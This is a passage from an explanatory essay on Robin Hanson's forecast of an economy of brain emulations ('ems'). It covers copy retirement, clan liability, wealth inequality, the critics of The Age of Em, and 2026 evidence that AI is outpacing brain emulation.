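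This would be very cheap for an em with savings. If those savings grow with an economy that doubles every month, they grow by about 2.3% a day. An em could then run at a thousandth of human speed forever on savings that would pay for only about an hour at full human speed, plus the cost of storing its mind, which doesn't fall when the mind slows down. An em could easily save that much over a career. But a plumber's copy that has worked for two hours would have to give up about half its pay, so firms would probably prefer copies that agree to end.

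Slow retirement is also risky. One subjective day would last 1,000 calendar days, during which the economy would double more than 30 times. Retired ems would depend even more than human investors on other people respecting their property through changes the retirees could not follow.

Copying also makes friendship complicated. If two friends make different numbers of copies, it isn't obvious which copy is friends with which, or whom to invite to a party. An em may grieve for a friend who has ended even though other copies of that friend are still running, because those copies don't remember the conversations the two had. Hanson's solution was to copy people in teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand. Members would find most of their friends and lovers inside the team, and the team could end or retire together. He thought teams would usually avoid having two copies of the same person, because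 that would be "a bit weird".

The larger teams don't fit well with the rest of the scenario. If most ems descend from about 300 humans, a team of 1,000 must either include duplicates or take most of its members from humans who have few copies. Hanson also thought there might be more demand for workers of one sex than the other, which would make it harder for everyone to find a partner within the team. The plumber's way of life is also incompatible with teams, unless copies of his teammates end every morning too.

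### Clans and stolen minds

A copy that will end in an hour has little to fear from punishment, so Hanson suggested that the law might hold its whole clan, meaning all the copies of the same original human, responsible for its crimes. Clans would have a reason to police their members to protect their reputation, and might also act as units in politics.

The case for punishing copies for each other's actions is stronger than the case for punishing relatives, which seems unfair. If one copy of George cheats a customer, people have good reason to wonder whether every copy with similar memories would do the same. The case weakens as copies diverge, and a copy who split off several subjective decades ago might reasonably object.

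Ems would probably worry a great deal about mind theft. A thief could torture or interrogate a stolen copy, or put it to work in competition with the victim, who would then struggle to recover the cost of training. Hanson said there were various solutions and singled out "open source" workers, who let anyone copy them with a few restrictions.

Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and an open source worker, whom anyone can copy for free, does ten units of work an hour. A rival who does eleven units on the same hardware can charge at most $1.10 an hour, so its training earns at most ten cents an hour. A thief has little to gain commercially from stealing the open source worker, but could still torture it. Hanson didn't say who would pay to train the open source worker, though a firm that sells hardware might have a reason to.

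### How unequal the em world would be

Hanson expected greater inequality among ems and measured it by the tail power, α. In a power law, the number of items larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). With α = 1, known as Zipf's law, items ten times as large are ten times as rare, and each range of sizes holds about the same total. With α = 1.4, items ten times as large are about 25 times as rare, so the largest items hold a smaller share. With α below 1, a few of the largest items hold most of the total.

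In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson put α near 1 for today's cities, firms and nations, and near 2 for the number of people who share a surname. He attributed the difference to whether members succeed or fail together. A shock to a city or firm affects everyone in it, whereas people named Smith mostly do well or badly on their own. Copies in a clan would share skills and a reputation, so clans should become much more unequal than families are now. In a companion post, Hanson argued that a few clans would dominate each occupation, as a few firms dominate most product markets. He cited brand data in which 83% of the product categories with a clear estimate had an α below 1. Even so, he thought probably no clan, city, firm, nation or individual would hold more than a third of its total.

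Hanson said the richest person in 2012 had about $50 billion, or 0.02% of the world's wealth, and projected that the richest person in the em world would own 3%. In his earlier Overcoming Bias post *Future Wealth Inequity*, he had started from $75 billion, or 0.04%, and projected 4%. He probably published that post on 13 January 2012, nine months before the talk. The post gives no year, but a reader's comment on Overcoming Bias links to an article from January 2012, and Hanson added a note late on 14 January that the post had been up for a whole day without a comment. The other two posts share a date, apparently soon afterwards.

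Both projections assume that α for wealth falls from about 1.4 to 1. Rich people today tend to spend more as they get richer, then die and leave their money to children with different habits. An em who can pay for its hardware doesn't have to die, and could reinvest most of its wealth indefinitely. Em fortunes would then grow and shrink more like firms and cities do.

With α = 1, the second richest person has half as much as the richest, the third has a third as much, and so on. If the richest has W, the total for N people is W(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), or about W(ln N + 0.58), so the richest person's share is about 1/(ln N + 0.58).

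| Population | Richest person's share | Number who hold half of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.3% | about 63,000 |
| 1 trillion | 3.5% | about 750,000 |
| 1 quadrillion | 2.8% | about 24 million |

This probably explains why the two forecasts differ. The blog's 4% fits today's population, and the talk's 3% fits a world with trillions of ems or more. The same method with α = 1.4 and seven billion people gives the richest person 0.044%, very close to the figure the blog started from.

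Hanson reassured the audience that everyone else would still own the other 97%, but the last column suggests they could share it very unequally. If Zipf's law held for the whole population, the richest one in 110,000 people would own half the world's wealth, even with only seven billion people. With α = 1.4, the richest 9%, nearly, would own half. Hanson predicted Zipf's law only for the richest part of the distribution, so these numbers may exaggerate the inequality, but the richest person's share is still a poor measure of how everyone else is doing.

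The fall in α is the weakest step. In a preliminary paper, *Zipf's Law*, Toda (2016) derives the law from a model in which each unit combines several inputs, one of them in fixed supply. Toda uses this to explain why cities and firms, which consist of people, follow the law while wealth does not. If that is right, longer lives alone would not bring α for wealth down to 1. Hanson's post also lists a roughly fixed number of people among the causes for firms and cities, but his argument about em wealth relies only on long lifetimes. The number of people isn't fixed in an em economy, so it is uncertain whether even cities and firms would still follow the law.

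Inequality between individuals would also differ from inequality between clans. In his Overcoming Bias post *Em Redistribution*, Hanson noted that most members of a large, successful clan would earn close to subsistence, while people who weren't in demand might make only a few copies of themselves and give those copies comfortable incomes. A tax on rich individuals to help poor ones would therefore take from the copies of less successful humans and give to the copies of the most successful.

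## From the talk to The Age of Em, and what critics said

Vernor Vinge responded to Hanson's talk from the same stage later that day. He expected people to meet more and more ideas that "come close to being something new under the sun", and gave as examples Hanson's talk and another that day by Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped develop Skype. Vinge added that people had discussed such situations before, though probably not before 1970.

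Vinge was less convinced by the technology. When a listener asked about whole brain emulation, he said that a perfect brain scan would need breakthroughs radically different from anything anyone could point to. He thought AGI could instead lead to something like uploads, in the form of programs that claimed to be uploads and might even be fooled into believing it, and that a society somewhat like Hanson's might follow. AGI would come first in this scenario, whereas Hanson later assumed in his book that emulations would.

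A notice for a London event that December overstated Vinge's compliment. It said he had described the two talks as refutations of the saying that there is nothing new under the sun, when he had said only that such ideas come close. Hanson (2012) quoted the notice in a blog post, *Em Econ, London Style*.

### Drafts and readers

Hanson spoke about ems at least three more times in December 2012. He spoke in Washington on the 7th, then at an Oxford conference on the impacts of AGI, and a few days later in London, apparently on the 15th, where he and Tallinn shared a three-hour session. In Washington, someone asked whether an emulation would need a whole simulated body as well as a brain. According to the minutes of PSW Science, Hanson thought it wouldn't need an exact copy of the body, because people already extend their sense of their body to cars, heavy machinery and avatars.

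By February 2013, Hanson had a draft of a book, and Nikola Danaylov, who hosts the podcast Singularity 1 on 1, had read it. After the two argued about it on the podcast, Danaylov (2013), in *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, called parts of the draft "extremist politics in disguise". He objected to punishing copies collectively, handing law and policing to private firms, and giving an em that runs 1,000 times faster 1,000 times as many votes. He also objected to deleting ems that can't pay for their storage, which he compared to shooting tenants who fall behind on the rent. He argued that no social science could justify such things, because they are ethical and political questions.

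Some of this criticism treats a forecast as advice. One can predict that a firm would delete ems who don't pay without thinking that it should. But Danaylov had a point about the assumptions behind the forecasts. Hanson assumed light regulation to simplify the analysis, and a lightly regulated world will naturally have few protections for people who run out of money. A reader who forgets this assumption could easily mistake the result for an economic finding. The book also goes beyond forecasting to give policy advice, such as mixing em and human institutions.

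Hanson kept the votes in *The Age of Em*. He argues that giving each em one vote would work badly, presumably because anyone could win an election by making copies. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him, though it would need intrusive monitoring. An em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much to run as 1,000 copies at human speed, so weighting by speed gives both the same influence. It also ties votes to spending on hardware, so it probably did not reassure Danaylov.

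Later, apparently in September 2013, Hanson invited readers of his blog to apply to criticise the draft. One commenter warned that an application process would produce the sort of feedback people give their boss. Another suggested that Hanson send the draft to his worst enemies, though he might have to pay them. The draft was then 62,000 words long, and 137 readers sent comments. Eighteen months later, Hanson announced in *Oxford To Publish The Age Of Em* that Oxford University Press would publish a version that had grown to 212,000 words.

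The hardback came out on 1 June 2016. It was probably shorter than that version, since Hanson later said a 9,000-word review was 6% of the book's length, which implies about 150,000 words. A revised paperback with 18% more text followed in June 2018.

### What the book changed

The book keeps the talk's method and most of its conclusions. It commits to more numbers, and it changes a few answers.

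| | Talk (2012) | Book (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the economy | a month, a week or less | one month, as a working figure |
| Length of the em era | no estimate | a year or two |
| Typical speed factor | none given | about 1,000x |
| Originals who supply most workers | a few hundred | about 1,000 |
| Changes to em minds | none in the early era | a limited set of tweaks |
| Home of the very fastest ems | city centres | often the edges of cities |

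The new numbers are consistent with each other. If the economy doubles every month, an em at 1,000x experiences about 83 subjective years between doublings, so it can finish a career before its job changes much. An em at 100x would see the economy double about every eight subjective years. Hanson therefore expects ems slower than 1,000x to see their jobs change during their careers. An era of a year or two would last one or two thousand subjective years for a typical em.

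Hanson estimated the era's length from the same kind of historical comparison as his growth rates, so the estimate is just as uncertain. But it fills a gap in the talk, where he had put off mergers and rebuilt minds until later without saying when.

Moving the fastest ems out of the centre also makes sense. At several million times human speed, an em can hold a natural conversation only with others within a few metres, so it gains little from having the rest of the city nearby.

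Spurs, the short-lived copies, are much more prominent in the book. Hanson expects them to do most em work, often in tasks that take about a subjective hour. He says they cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay to run them while they rest or sleep.

Spurs also have less obvious uses. Suppose an em knows a secret that would change a colleague's mind. Each puts a copy of itself into a sealed "safe", where the first copy reveals the secret and the second decides whether it is convincing. Only a yes or no leaves the safe, so the colleague learns whether the secret is a good reason without learning what it is. Similarly, a police spur could search private records, report only the crimes it finds, and then end.

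Most of the book's new material concerns social life. Hanson expects ems to return to religion and ritual, perhaps with group singing, although churches would need to decide what counts as death and whether one copy is responsible for another's sins. Ems don't need sex to reproduce, so some may suppress it, but he thinks romance would probably survive. If employers want more workers of one sex than the other, a couple could run at different speeds or make different numbers of spurs. Most ems would be at the age when people do their job best, which he puts at 50 or more. He expects them to be calmer, more trusting and less likely to commit crimes than younger people.

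The book is also more explicit that ems would be poor by our standards and that their poverty would shape their values. Hanson argues that wealth has let people drift from the values of farmers, such as hard work, hierarchy and religion, towards those of foragers, such as leisure and sharing, and that ems on subsistence wages would drift back. The chapters on culture rely heavily on this theory, which is much more contestable than the supply and demand reasoning behind the wage forecast.

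### Whether anyone can forecast in such detail

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment. Hanson partly answers this in the book, where he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall. If the analysis is worthless when the assumptions fail, these figures imply he gave the assumptions roughly a one in three chance of holding.

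The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted those odds in *Book Review* (2016), a long and mostly admiring review on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He accepted that Hanson wasn't technically overconfident, but found the level of detail strange, since the book spends two pages on how people in the far future might swear.

Alexander also checked Hanson's evidence that forecasting works. Most of the examples were forecasts of simple quantities, such as population or the cost of batteries, only 10 to 30 years ahead. The one comparable attempt to describe a whole society was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins. Watkins predicted telephones that could call anywhere, but also peas as large as beets and the end of all insects. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions at least somewhat correct.

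Eight out of 28 is 29%, almost exactly the success rate Hanson claimed for himself. The two figures measure different things, and Watkins is only one case, but his record doesn't show that Hanson's stated odds are too high. The book's tone is even throughout, so readers can't tell from it which 30% to believe.

Alexander also objected to an argument Hanson often makes, that the em world would adopt more efficient institutions because it is more competitive than ours. Hanson expects these to include prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades. Watkins had reasoned in much the same way when he predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. The objection seems right for the chapters on business and law. Competition does remove waste, but firms today compete hard too, and Hanson has had only mixed success in getting them to use prediction markets. The forecast of low wages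 doesn't depend on this argument, since it requires only that some people copy themselves and undercut the rest.

### How human ems would stay

Alexander worried most about what competition would do to the ems themselves. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with software, and then sells its batteries only to other companies run by software. Each change raises profits. If every company did this, the economy could go on growing with no person left to benefit from it. Alexander called this the "Ascended Economy", an idea he took from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. He saw the em world as an early stage of it.

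This argument is stronger if em minds can be tweaked. The talk treated them as unalterable, but in the book people can make small changes to them, and Hanson suggests that ems might reduce their interest in sex. Alexander expected employers to go much further. A stimulant could act on one region of an em's brain, with no risk to a body, and keep the em focused on its work all day. An employer with access to the reward centre could make the em want only to work. Researchers could also develop such changes quickly, because they could test them on thousands of copies and restore any copies that went wrong.

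In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this underrates how useful ordinary human traits are. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, and a wandering mind can notice problems that a focused one misses. Love and sex help people form relationships, and workers who ignore relationships often lose out to those who don't. He offered as an example Alexander, who had a demanding job, also wrote long, careful essays, and was the kind of worker an em economy would copy. Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress sex and daydreaming would make Alexander much more productive.

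Hanson is probably right that crude changes would make most workers worse. But a commenter under his reply pointed out that a company would need only a small improvement. If a modified em did the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an industry, and whoever designed it could collect a share of their wages. The rest of the book assumes that small advantages decide who gets copied, so it is hard to see why this one would not. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era, but with ems running at 1,000 times human speed, that era might last only months of calendar time.

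They also disagreed about whether such a world would be good. Hanson argues in the book that it does well by utilitarian standards, because it would hold a huge number of ems, most of whom would find their lives worth living. He asks readers who dislike it to first consider it from the ems' point of view, as parents should with children whose values they reject. Alexander granted that the utilitarian case was hard to answer, but noted that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, full employment and little crime. In his reply, Hanson attributed the disagreement to Alexander's preference for leisure over work. That answers only part of the objection, since Alexander was less worried about long hours than about minds that could no longer care about anything but work.

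Other readers missed the humans. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan wrote that an author with no view on whether ems are people would have given roughly half the book to biological humans. Hanson's stated reason for saying little about them is that they would be marginal, which makes their fate harder to predict. It would also be the part of the forecast that matters most to many of his readers. (Not everyone minded. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* called the book "fascinating".)

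### Whether ems would come first

In the book, Hanson assumes that when ems arrive, AI built in other ways will be less than halfway to human ability. This assumption, which matters more than any of these disputes, would give ems an era in which they are the best workers available.

He based this on informal conversations with AI researchers, who typically told him that their own field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in the past 20 years. At that rate, AI would cover 25 to 50% in the century he allowed for ems, which is presumably where "less than halfway" comes from. The whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

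Alexander thought the argument was lopsided. Surveys of hundreds of AI researchers generally gave estimates of less than 50 years, but Hanson relied on his own conversations instead. For brain emulation, he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists. Hanson also argued that more research funding would not speed AI up much, citing a study of government spending on crop research. Alexander added that engineers have usually succeeded without copying biology. Planes don't flap their wings, and in 2016 AI could beat chess grandmasters while nobody could properly simulate a worm. In his reply, Hanson did not address these points, except to say that he claimed less expertise on how likely the scenario was.

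Ten years later, Alexander's side of the argument looks much stronger. In September 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the Singularity seemed to have already started, and that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Tabarrok (2026) quoted the post in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. People have not agreed on a scale for "halfway to human level", but AI that can take over the work of a leading theorist is hard to place below the midpoint.

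Forecasts support the same conclusion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, so physical work still lags behind. That lag does very little to support Hanson's premise, because Hanson expected about 80% of em work to take place in virtual offices.

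Brain emulation has advanced too, from a much lower base. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They also used language models to search the literature and draft some of their report, a small sign that language models are ahead of brain emulation.

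The best-known emulation of 2026 also lacks the ability to learn, which Hanson's economy needs. In March, the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly whose 139,255 neurons make a virtual body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that it can't form memories, because the model has no rules for how connections change with experience. Hanson's firms train one em and then copy it, so an em that couldn't learn would be of little use to them.

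Learning may be the hardest part to add. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on LessWrong in 2026, explains that the rules for lasting changes in the brain depend on chemistry that current methods can't follow over time. Researchers have to destroy the tissue to see individual connections, so they can look at each one only once. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might still talk sensibly, but it would drift away from the original person, as someone might change after years on a drug that affects the brain.

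Money is another obstacle. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of mapping a mouse brain at 200 to 300 million dollars for the images and 7 to 21 billion for people to check them. AI is quickly reducing the cost of checking. For a human brain, the LessWrong memo estimates that the imaging alone would now cost about 100 billion dollars with electron microscopes, or perhaps 4 billion with a newer method that swells the tissue until the connections are visible under light microscopes. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as probably a few decades away. That is sooner than Hanson's century but later than the date for full automation given by Erdil, the more cautious of Patel's two guests.

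Hanson has bet money on his premise that ems will come before AGI built from scratch. Matthew Barnett, who took the other side, put the question to the forecasting site Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance. This is far below the one in three that his own figures imply for all his key assumptions together. Hanson still speaks on the subject, and the Foresight Institute lists a talk he gave under the book's title at its 2026 meeting in Puerto Rico.

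The premise could still come true if governments stopped AI research for decades but let brain emulation continue. Otherwise, Vinge's order looks more likely, with AGI first and uploads, real or imitation, afterwards. AGI might help to build real uploads. According to the LessWrong memo's estimate, even with superintelligent help this would take about six months at best, and could easily take more than a year, because somebody has to slice, stain and image the tissue.

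But those ems would arrive in an economy where AI systems could already do the work for less. The memo estimates that running one em at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 ems. Even if a chip cost only $1 an hour, an em would have to earn at least $10,000 an hour to pay for its hardware. That cost would fall as computers improved, but so would the cost of running the AI systems.
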